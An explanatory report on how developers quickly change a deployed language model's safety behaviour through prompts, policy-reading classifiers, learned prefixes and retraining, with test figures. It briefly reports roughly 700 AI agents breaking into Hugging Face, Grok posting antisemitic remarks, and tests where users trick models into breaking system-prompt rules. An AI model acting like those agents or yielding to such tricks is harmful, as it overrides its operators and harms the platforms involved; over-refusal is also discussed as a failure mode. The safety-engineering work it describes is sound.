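# Changing a language model's safety behaviour in days: fast re-alignment, regression testing and the risk of checking too little

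## How a released model's safety behaviour is set, and where the months went

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft release these models as chat assistants, coding tools and agents that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each company decides what its models should refuse, what they should help with, and how carefully they should handle requests in between. A model's safety behaviour is the pattern of refusals, warnings and help that users actually get.

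That pattern sometimes has to change. A government passes a law, a model does damage in public, or the developer decides its own rules were too strict, and a model that millions of people already use must answer some requests differently. Re-alignment, the work of making that change, used to take months. Models can now label data, write training examples and grade answers, so a developer can do much of the work in days. Checking the changed model may not have sped up as much, and a developer in a hurry can check too little.

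### The layers of a deployed system

A model's text comes out in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a given conversation x, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

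The model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities. A developer can therefore alter what users see by changing the weights, changing x, or blocking y before it reaches them.

Pre-training initially sets the model's weights. The developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, from which it learns language, facts and skills, including dangerous ones. After pre-training alone, the model continues whatever text it is given and does not consistently refuse anything. Pre-training is also the most expensive step, and developers do not repeat it just because a rule has changed.

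Post-training, which comes after pretraining, turns the model into an assistant. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or choose good answers, including good refusals, and training makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a reward model, which imitates people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a grader, a model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. Fine-tuning in general means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and developers do this when they re-align a released model by training.

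The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It changes the input x but leaves the weights alone. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not, so that the developer can block the ones that break a rule. The developer can retrain or replace the classifier without changing the assistant's weights or x. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also lists monitoring, enforcement of the company's policies and product features such as memory among the parts of the system that matter beyond the model.

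A developer can make the same rule change in any of these layers. Suppose a new law forbids assistants from writing crash diets for children. The developer could add a line to the system prompt for young users' accounts the same afternoon, train a classifier to catch such diets, or fine-tune the model to decline requests for them. It might well do all three, starting with the quickest.

### What a policy is, and what changes it

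A policy is the set of written rules for how a model should respond to given kinds of request. One public example is OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since. It separates hard rules, which no user or business customer can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb. Abusing the user is only forbidden by default, so if a user asks to be insulted for fun, the model should generally comply. The spec also includes short worked examples of how to apply the rules. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the policy if it starts by demanding an ethical justification.

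The policy text describes how the models are meant to behave, and OpenAI usually writes it to run "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present". OpenAI gives several reasons why the models people use do not fully match it. Training can lag behind the text, can teach behaviour the text rules out, and can never cover every situation that arises in real use. Changing the model therefore takes more than rewriting the policy.

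The company says most revisions of its Model Spec have one of four causes: public complaints and puzzling cases, problems that staff find during development and testing, changes in higher-level safety commitments, and new capabilities or products. The last of these led to the rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18. A new product can also lead governments to issue rules. Wu and colleagues give the example of the AI agent OpenClaw, whose rapid rise in 2026 raised such pressing safety concerns that governments urgently issued rules for it while good training data for those rules was still scarce.

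Incidents can add urgency to changes already under way. Microsoft had been working for months on new rules for its own models when, in July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Microsoft published a draft of the rules that September, the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, cited the break-in as a reason to hurry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters report.

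Some changes loosen a rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a version that supported the freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete example, in which a user writes that severe anxiety is affecting their work and sleep. Under the old policy, the model declines to discuss mental health and recommends a professional. The new policy allows it to suggest breathing and grounding exercises, while still recommending professional help and, in a crisis, a helpline. Loosening a rule requires care because the developer wants the model to stop refusing one kind of request but keep refusing all the similar kinds it refused before.

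### The stages of a cycle, and its clock

A re-alignment cycle runs from a policy change to a released model or safeguard that follows the new policy. It has six stages.

1. Write the rule. Staff draft the text, argue over hard cases and get it approved.
2. Make examples and graders. Policy experts label a small golden set, the standard for everything that comes after. The developer then needs a much larger stock of prompts and good answers to train on, and graders whose scores agree with the experts' labels.
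3. Change the system, through the prompt, the classifiers, the weights or some mixture. If the weights change, the result is a candidate model: an updated model still under test.
4. Test. The candidate has to follow the new rule and also keep what the old version did well. A regression is behaviour that was right in the old version and is worse in the new one.
5. Release the update, to everyone at once or to a growing share of users.
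6. Watch what happens in real use.

The time needed to change a rule runs from the developer's decision to change it until a system that follows the new rule has reached its intended users. Monitoring continues afterwards, and the findings may start the next cycle. Claims about speed often cover only part of this process. For instance, OpenAI's 2023 claim to have cut policy cycles from months to hours concerned the writing and labelling of content-moderation rules and involved no retraining of an assistant.

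"Follows the new rule" also needs a definition, or a developer could stop the clock whenever it liked. Wu and colleagues offer one. Take a policy C and a request x. Let S(x) be the set of answers to x that are safe under C, and let H(x) be the smaller set of answers that are both safe and helpful. A model follows C if

- for harmful requests, the probability that its answer lies in S(x) is at least 1 − ε;
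- for harmless requests, the probability that its answer lies in H(x) is at least 1 − δ.

Here ε is the rate of violations the developer will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated rate of unhelpful or needlessly restrictive answers. A model that refused everything would meet the first condition but fail the second. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Both conditions cover only the new policy, so a candidate could meet them and still have become worse at mathematics or less strict about a rule the developer didn't mean to change. The test stage therefore has to check for regressions too.

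### Where the months went

Much of the time went on labelling data by hand. Preference data, which much post-training uses, consists of prompts with two answers each, where a person has marked the better answer. Those judgements reflect the rules in force at the time, so a policy change makes some of them wrong, and someone has to check the data to find out which. Sen Sharma and colleagues put the cost of the original data collection in the millions of dollars and call a fresh full-scale labelling project for every new policy "economically and logistically untenable". Even the public research dataset in their own experiments, PKU-SafeRLHF, holds more than 70,000 such comparisons.

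The labellers had to learn the rules before they could apply them. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes this problem on online platforms, where content policies are long and keep changing. People read the policies differently, and some moderators take longer than others to learn a revision, so their labels differ. The developer has to find out whether a labeller misread the rule or the rule itself was unclear, amend the text, and have people label again. Each round delays the start of training.

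Retraining added delay because reinforcement learning often runs in several stages, each of which needs data or scores from the one before. Wu and colleagues explain that if the developer trains only on the new rule, the model may lose things it learned earlier, but repeating all of post-training costs too much to do at every change of policy. Outside testing came last because it needs a finished candidate. The testers also need access to the model and time to explore it, and if they find something serious, the developer has to retrain the model and ask them to test it again.

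Models can now do much of the second stage. A model can label examples using the policy text, and experts need only examine the cases where its labels differ from their own. It can also write the training prompts. Wu and colleagues gave a strong model the text of a safety policy and had it write requests that would violate the policy and that varied in category, severity and wording. They used no human labels or existing safety dataset. The quality of the requests was uneven, especially for new risks where the model itself was weak, so they added a filter that kept the requests where the policy changed the answer most.

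Sen Sharma and colleagues instead reused the old data. A model checks both answers in each old comparison against the new policy. If the answer that people once preferred is still acceptable, the comparison stands. If only the rejected answer is acceptable now, the method reverses the preference. If neither is acceptable, training pushes the model away from both. This avoids collecting new human labels, and the resulting model came fairly close in quality to one trained in full on gold-standard labels. Human judges still preferred the gold-standard model in 68 per cent of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 75 per cent on a synthetic dataset.

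The stages at the start and end of the process have changed less. A model can draft a rule, but people still have to decide what the rule should be and take responsibility for it. Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and staff from many departments, including legal and policy, give input before a broad group approves an update. Experts still label the golden set, because a grader has to be checked against labels it didn't produce. Automation inside a company doesn't shorten a public consultation or make outside testers available sooner.

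### Two speeds

Microsoft's draft code shows how long a cycle can take when a developer starts with principles and consults the public on them. Microsoft AI published the draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026 to govern the models Microsoft builds itself. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists its red lines, which neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override. They include a ban on any help with cyberattacks, including exploit code, and a requirement that the models never resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. BNN Bloomberg reported that the company had by then worked on the text for five to six months and had consulted experts. Six weeks of public comment followed, on open questions such as how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. Microsoft planned to train models on the code only after the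 comment period, and the revised version is to guide development from 2027.

Drafting must therefore have begun in March or April 2026, at least eight months before the first model development under the finished code. It will take longer still for a model trained that way to reach users. Microsoft spent those first months on deciding what the rules should be, not on labelling or computation. That may be justified for a document meant to shape every later model.

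OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised its policy for model behaviour around five values on 29 October 2026. The company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was still exploring ways to train them on it. This account comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that relays Reuters.

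At the other extreme, a developer can rewrite a system prompt within hours, and every conversation that starts afterwards will include the new instruction. But this does not have the same effect as training. Wu and colleagues compared a policy placed only in the system prompt with the same policy trained into the weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, the average rate of unsafe answers across four sets of harmful requests and attempts to trick the model was 31.5 per cent with no policy, 19.3 per cent with the policy in the prompt and 7.0 per cent after training. The share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that the model answered fell from 94.4 per cent with no policy to 85.2 per cent with the policy in the prompt and 88.8 per cent after training. On a model twice the size, the prompt alone was much more effective, cutting unsafe answers from 23.9 to 7.5 per cent,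 though training cut them further, to 3.0 per cent. Both models are far smaller than the commercial assistants of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap in those assistants.

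## Changing the rules without retraining the model

The quickest changes leave the main model's weights alone. A developer can rewrite the policy that a classifier applies, edit the system prompt, or attach a short learned prefix to the model's input. Classifiers and prompts need a policy text that a model will interpret as its writers intended. OpenAI described a method for producing such a text in 2023.

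### Testing the wording on a golden set

OpenAI designed the method for content moderation and used GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. Policy experts write a policy and label a small number of examples to create a golden set. GPT-4 then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy's wording and revise it. They repeat the labelling and revision until they are satisfied with the policy.

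In the earlier example of the law against crash diets for children, the experts might want a rule for deciding which requests to block. The drafts and labels here are invented.

- Draft 1: "Block a child's request for a crash diet."
- Draft 2: "Block any request for a rapid weight-loss plan for someone under 18, whoever asks."
- Draft 3: Draft 2, plus "Allow help with following a plan that a doctor has prescribed."

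| Request | Experts' label | Model, draft 1 | Model, draft 2 | Model, draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 14-year-old wants a crash diet before a party | block | block | block | block |
| A father wants a crash diet for his 13-year-old | block | allow | block | block |
| A 16-year-old wrestler asks how to lose 5 kg by Friday | block | allow | block | block |
| A mother wants recipes for the strict diet her son's doctor prescribed | allow | allow | block | allow |
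| A 15-year-old asks why crash diets are dangerous | allow | allow | allow | allow |

Under the first draft, the model allows the father's request because he isn't a child, and the wrestler's request because it doesn't mention a diet. The experts had meant the rule to cover both. The second draft fixes both errors but blocks the mother's request, which the first draft had handled correctly. The third draft adds an exception for her, and the model's labels then match the experts'.

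The experts have now fitted the text to these five requests, so they need fresh examples to find out whether it works on others. The process can also miss gaps in the rule. If nobody thinks to include a teenager who doesn't give her age, the experts and the model can agree on every example even though the rule doesn't cover this common case.

OpenAI claimed that this process cut the development of a content policy "from months to hours", but gave no timings for particular policies. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Semafor that a company using the method would not need to recruit a large group of moderators. But OpenAI had found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so that ranking may be out of date.

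Once the wording is stable, the developer can have the large model apply it directly, or use the large model's labels to fine-tune a much smaller classifier that is cheaper to run. With the second option, the developer has to retrain whenever the policy changes, but only the small classifier.

Even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), because the work takes knowledge of both the subject and AI. Poor rules leave gaps, produce inconsistent decisions or block too much. To help developers, OpenAI released ready-made policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic or violent roleplay. It wrote them with input from outside groups such as Common Sense Media, and formatted them as prompts that a classifier can use immediately.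 OpenAI called the policies a starting point that developers should adapt, so they still have to test the wording on their own users' requests.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer builds an ordinary safety classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labelling them safe or unsafe under a policy and training a model to tell them apart. The training doesn't use the policy text, so the classifier learns the rule indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the rule changes, the developer has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

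OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented an alternative. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, take a written policy and a piece of content as input, reason in text about how the policy applies, and then label the content. If a developer edits the policy, the models apply the new version from the next item on. A gaming forum, for example, could use one to find posts about cheating. Anyone may download and modify the models.

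They are an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI built for its own products. The company trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how a policy leads to a label, so that it could also apply policies written later.

The hardest published test gave each model several policies at once. A model scored on an item only if its labels matched the golden set under every one of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

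| Model | Items with every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, then a leading general model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% |

Training on policy labelling therefore mattered more than size, and the smaller safeguard model did about as well as a far more capable general one. The score of 46 per cent also understates how accurate the model is on each policy. If a model labels correctly under each policy with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all k policies right is pᵏ. A score of 46.3 per cent would then correspond to about 86 per cent accuracy on each policy if there were five, and about 93 per cent if there were ten. OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies, so p remains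 unknown. Each added policy is another chance of a wrong label, and a model that handles a new rule well on its own may handle it less well alongside the existing ones, so the developer should test the whole set together.

The models scored similarly on two public datasets. OpenAI measured them with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that break the rule with the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags. On moderation data that OpenAI released in 2022, both safeguard models scored 82.9 per cent and Safety Reasoner scored 82.8. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, Safety Reasoner scored 81.3 per cent and the safeguard models just under 80.

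OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggested that training one might be worth the time for more complex risks. It recommended policy-reading models when a harm is new or changing, examples are scarce, or a small classifier would miss the nuances. A developer facing a sudden rule change usually has few examples, so it could start with a policy-reading model and train a dedicated classifier once it has collected enough.

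Reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. In some launches OpenAI spent as much as 16 per cent of total computation on safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm it reduces the cost with a cascade, in which a small, fast classifier picks out content on the subject and Safety Reasoner examines only that. If the small classifier costs c₁ per item, the large one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost per item is

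c₁ + f × c₂

When f is small, most of the expense disappears. But Safety Reasoner can't catch anything that the small classifier doesn't pass on. If the small one passes on 98 per cent of rule-breaking items and the large one recognises 95 per cent of those, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent. The small classifier also limits how fast the policy can change. A developer can rewrite the large model's policy in minutes, but if the new rule covers a subject that the small classifier doesn't pick out, the change will have no effect until someone retrains that classifier.

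OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel with the conversation, so that users don't have to wait for the check and the company can still step in if the check finds something unsafe. This works better for a long exchange than for a single dangerous answer, which the user may have read before the check finishes. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner instead checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time.

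The company often launches a new model with strict policies and a large computing budget, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks in practice. It can do this because updating a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. Users get more refusals in the first weeks, while the policies are still strict.

The written reasoning can help experts find out why a label was wrong, as in the golden-set loop. But OpenAI warned that it can include invented material, even language that doesn't match the policy the model was given. An expert who revises a rule because of such an explanation may be fixing a problem that doesn't exist, so they should check that the new wording changes the labels.

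### System prompts

The assistant takes a rule in the system prompt into account while it writes, so it can give a partial or more careful answer where a classifier could only block. The developer can add the rule quickly, without training data or a second model, but mistakes also take effect quickly. In July 2025, a change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok led it to post antisemitic remarks in public.

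Developers often use prompts to reinforce behaviour they have also trained. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewards its model Claude in training for treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The company also puts explicit instructions on neutrality in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer app.

A prompt works only as well as the model follows it, and users may try to talk the model out of following it. OpenAI tested this with very short rules, such as a system message telling the model not to write a certain phrase, like "access granted", while the user tried to trick it into doing so. The model gpt-oss-120b kept to the rule in 91.2 per cent of cases, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in 79.3 per cent. When the model was allowed to write the phrase only if a secret condition was met, the figures were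 78.0 and 63.9 per cent. Both models did better at protecting a password, at 96.5 and 94.7 per cent. These were open models from 2025, and the strongest assistants of late 2026 may well resist such tricks better. But the rules were far simpler than a real policy, which has exceptions and borderline cases.

A long policy is also harder to apply because the model has to find the relevant parts and weigh them against each other. The labelling test with several policies comes closer to this situation. In that test, gpt-5-thinking, which had no special training as a classifier, applied every policy correctly to only 43.2 per cent of items. This figure is not an error rate for assistants with long prompts, because labelling a text is a different task from answering a user and the scoring was strict. It is still a reason not to assume that a model will apply each paragraph of a long policy equally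 well. The comparison by Wu and colleagues is another, since training a policy into the weights cut unsafe answers further than putting it in the prompt did.

A developer who adds a rule to a long prompt should therefore retest the old rules as well as test the new one. This is much quicker than testing a retrained model, because the developer can run the same test items with the old and new prompts and look only at the answers that changed.

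### Learned prefixes

A developer can also use training to find a better prompt, which need not be made of words. Before a model processes text, it turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A learned prefix is a block of such lists placed before the embeddings of the user's text. Training adjusts only the numbers in the prefix, not the model's weights. The trained prefix usually doesn't correspond to any readable sentence, but the model processes it like extra tokens.

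Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, used this technique for what they call safety policy patching. They had in mind a vendor that wants to send customers a small fix for a known fault in a released model before the next major version. Their prefix has 50 of these artificial tokens. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the patch contains 204,800 numbers, about 0.003 per cent of the model's 6.7 billion. The file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with roughly 13 gigabytes for the model.

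The training pulls the faulty model M towards a safer reference model M′. Ideally it would find the prefix that minimises the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. For one next token it is

KL(M′ ‖ M with prefix) = Σ P′(v) × log [P′(v) / P(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible token v, P′ is the probability that M′ gives it and P is the probability that M gives it with the prefix attached. The value is zero when the two models agree exactly. Calculating it requires the probabilities of both models, and a vendor may be able to see only the text that M′ writes. Arif and colleagues therefore approximated it in two stages that need only text.

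1. Supervised fine-tuning. M′ answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix so that M becomes more likely to write the same answers.
2. Direct preference optimisation, a method of learning from pairs of answers. Each pair has a preferred answer from M′ and a rejected one from M. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, compared with the probabilities that M gave them without the prefix.

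For each pair, the second stage minimises

−log σ(β × r), where r = log [P₊(good) / P₀(good)] − log [P₊(bad) / P₀(bad)]

Here P₊ is the probability of an answer with the prefix, P₀ is the probability without it, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the prefix makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely. The researchers filtered out pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe, because the model would have learned little from them, and pairs in which even the better answer was harmful, because the model would have learned the wrong thing.

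Both stages were necessary. After the first, the patched model wrote fluently but still identified the safe answer in a pair no better than chance. The second stage alone made the model less toxic but damaged its writing.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue opening lines known to draw toxic text, 25 times per line, and counted the lines that produced at least one toxic continuation. They compared the patch with a one-line instruction, "Generate safe responses." The last two columns give perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model. Lower figures usually mean more fluent text.

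| Model | Unchanged | One-line prompt | Patch | Reference model | Perplexity, unchanged | Perplexity, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.0 | 14.4 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.1 | 12.6 |

The patch did far better than the prompt, though the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage on the two Llama models, which had only been pre-trained and had never learned to follow instructions. On two of the models, the patch also beat the reference it was trained to imitate, probably because the preferred answer in each training pair was the least toxic of 25 that the reference had generated. The improvement carried over to a different set of prompts, where the toxic rate of Llama-2-7B fell from 84.2 to 5.8 per cent. The patch reduced fluency, most of all on Llama-3-8B.

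For gender bias, Arif and colleagues used prompts about people at work. On Llama-2-7B, the patch reduced the share of sentences containing a gendered word from 66 per cent to 1 per cent. This measure is crude because it counts "the nurse finished her shift" as biased whatever the context. The patch had mostly taught the model to avoid gendered words. The model's internal preference for female or male pronouns fell much less, from 0.63 to 0.49, where zero means no preference.

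In the third experiment, the researchers put 320 harmful requests to each of three models that complied too readily, Gemma2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. With the patch, the models gave unsafe answers about as rarely as the safe reference models did, while a one-line prompt helped only modestly. The patched models were also as resistant as the reference models to attacks that adapt to a model's refusals. However, LlamaGuard-3, the classifier used to judge the answers, had also been used to select the training pairs, so a patch fitted to that classifier's judgements would also have scored well. Counting unsafe answers also doesn't measure over-refusal, which a developer would have to test separately before shipping the patch.

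Patches save less training time than their size suggests. The usual lightweight alternative is LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the model. In the toxicity experiment, a LoRA with about 200 times as many parameters as the patch took 2.32 hours to train, compared with 1.70 hours for the patch. LoRA reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73 per cent against 69. The patch's main advantages are that it slowed the model by 2.5 per cent, against 24 per cent for LoRA, and that a vendor can send it over a slow connection or withdraw it without changing the model's weights.

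Combining patches worked badly, which is a serious problem for a developer who expects to issue a new one after every incident. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B, a toxicity patch alone left a toxic rate of 43 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent in the main results for the same model, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on how the patch is trained. When the researchers tried to fix both toxicity and bias, averaging the two patches brought the toxic rate back to 100 per cent, and placing one after the other gave 83 per cent. Training a single patch first on toxicity and then on bias gave the best result, 58 per cent. Mixing the old toxicity examples into the bias training, known as rehearsal, left that rate unchanged but improved the bias score and the fluency of the answers to toxic prompts. A vendor with several faults to fix would do better to train one new patch for all of them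 and test it as a whole than to keep adding separate ones.

The method also assumes that a safer reference model exists. It can belong to a different model family, since an Aya model worked as a reference for the Llama models. But when a law introduces a completely new rule, there may not yet be a model that follows it, so the developer would have to make one or write the good answers another way.

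### A fix protects only where its layer is present

Each of these fixes sits outside the model's weights, so it protects only the conversations where it is applied. Many conversations with commercial models take place outside the developer's own app. Other companies use an application programming interface (API) to build the same models into their own products, with their own system prompts, so a rule in the prompt of the developer's app does not apply there. A classifier covers only the traffic that passes through it, and a customer who runs a model on its own computers may never install a patch, or may remove it.

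Election safeguards added to a company's chatbot may not cover its API. In early 2024, journalists at Proof News and researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study put voting questions to five models through their APIs, and experts found many of the answers inaccurate. Companies replied that their election safeguards were in the consumer chatbots. Anthropic said it would add its safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the API version later. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* then tried six of the questions on the two companies' chatbots. One question was whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. OpenAI's GPT-4 had said yes through the API and Claude had given no definite answer, but both chatbots explained that Texas bans clothing promoting a candidate near polling places.

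Some of that improvement may have come from changes made in the weeks between the two tests, and six questions is a very small sample. OpenAI and Anthropic had also each promised to direct people who asked such questions to a particular voting-information website, but neither company's chatbot did so once. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for delaying its new election prompt. Developers therefore need to check that a safeguard is running in the product it was built for, as well as find out where else it is missing.

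By 2026 Anthropic had a banner on Claude.ai that directed users with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. In tests before the midterm elections, its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to at least 99.8 per cent of 600 requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate. The tests mainly measured whether the models refused abuse and helped with honest campaign work, so they show little about how often answers about registration deadlines were correct. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated that 0.51 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, which excludes questions asked through other companies' products.

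That October, an outside test examined 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 contested races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Accuracy differed substantially between platforms, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish. Differences between platforms can come from the model, its access to current web pages or the safeguards around it, and accuracy figures alone don't show which is responsible.

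To isolate the effect of the safeguards, someone would have to ask a model's consumer app and its API the same questions on the same day and record which safeguards were on. A developer can run that comparison itself before announcing that a rule has changed.

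## Retraining a released model on a new policy

A rule trained into the weights applies wherever the model runs, including in other companies' products and on customers' own computers. The developer has to pay for a training run and needs examples or scores that reflect the new rule. Several methods now produce these from the policy text instead of from human labels.

### From human labels to written rules

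*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, in which Anthropic researchers trained a harmless assistant using about ten written principles instead of human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harm in the reward model's training data, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. One stated aim was to make it faster to change the objective by avoiding the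 need for new human labels each time.

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. OpenAI wanted finer control, down to the tone of a refusal. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward for an answer y to a request x is

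R(x, y) = R₀(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

Here R₀ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a number based on the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each request. For a request the assistant should refuse, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one harmful answer. The researchers then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers in the order the policy required. There are only about twenty weights, so this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The reinforcement learning that follows takes far longer. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

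Mu and colleagues compared rule-based rewards with training on human safety labels, using a model of about GPT-4's size, and found that the rewards led to slightly more unsafe answers but much less over-refusal. In a blind review by members of the team, the model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers but complied with only 84.7 per cent of harmless requests. With rule-based rewards, 97.3 per cent of answers were safe and the model complied with 97.0 per cent of harmless requests. The review included only 70 requests that called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, the gap in safety was somewhat larger, with 96.0 per cent of answers safe under rule-based rewards and 99.8 per cent under human labels.

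In another experiment, closer to re-alignment, the researchers added rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. The resulting assistant was safer and over-refused 10 per cent less, although nobody had relabelled the old data. The method needs a capable grader. The largest grader was right about 93.6 per cent of the statements, and the smallest about only 43.8 per cent.

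OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models on the text of a safety policy. The company's o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer, learned its safety specifications and how to find the passage that applies to a request. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a judge model scores their answers against the specification during training, whereas older methods relied on human labellers. The rules are stored in the model's weights, so editing the policy doesn't affect the model until the developer retrains it or adds the new text to the prompt.

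### Sorting the old preference data

TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), a method from Sen Sharma and colleagues, reuses the preference data that shaped the model's current behaviour. A model first checks each old pair of answers against the new policy. Depending on the result, training then reverses the preference, penalises both answers or keeps the old preference.

A new version of the earlier mental-health rule might read: "Offer simple coping exercises and recommend professional help. Do not just decline. Leave changes of medication to the doctor." The pairs below are invented.

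| Request | Answer people once preferred | Answer they rejected | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety keeps me awake. What can I do? | "I can't discuss mental health. Please see a professional." | Describes a breathing exercise and suggests seeing a doctor if the problem lasts | Invert |
| I've felt low since I lost my job. | "I can't discuss mental health. Please see a professional." | "A few drinks in the evening will help." | Punish |
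| Can I stop taking my antidepressants? | "Please ask the doctor who prescribed them before you change anything." | "Yes, if you feel better." | Retain |

In the second row, the old refusal now breaks the policy, but the advice to drink is no better, so the method can't just reverse every preference that has become wrong.

Each action has its own loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. Let a be the answer that people once preferred and b the one they rejected. Let P be the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the old model. Then r(y) = log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] is positive if training has made answer y more likely and negative if it has made y less likely. The losses are

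- invert: −log σ(β × [r(b) − r(a)])
- punish: −log σ(−β × r(a)) − log σ(−β × r(b))
- retain: KL(P₀ ‖ P), measured along answer a

The symbols σ and β mean the same as in the formula for learned prefixes. The first loss is that formula with the pair reversed, so it falls as b becomes more likely relative to a. The second loss falls as both answers become less likely. The third, the KL anchor, keeps the model close to its old probabilities on requests where the old answer is still right.

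The full objective adds them up:

total loss = Σ invert + Σ w × punish + α × Σ retain

The constant α sets the strength of the anchor. Each pair has its own weight w, which the researchers calculate by comparing the direction in which that pair would push the model's parameters with the direction in which a small batch of correctly sorted pairs would push them. The more closely the two directions agree, the larger w is, so training concentrates on the corrections that help most with the policy as a whole.

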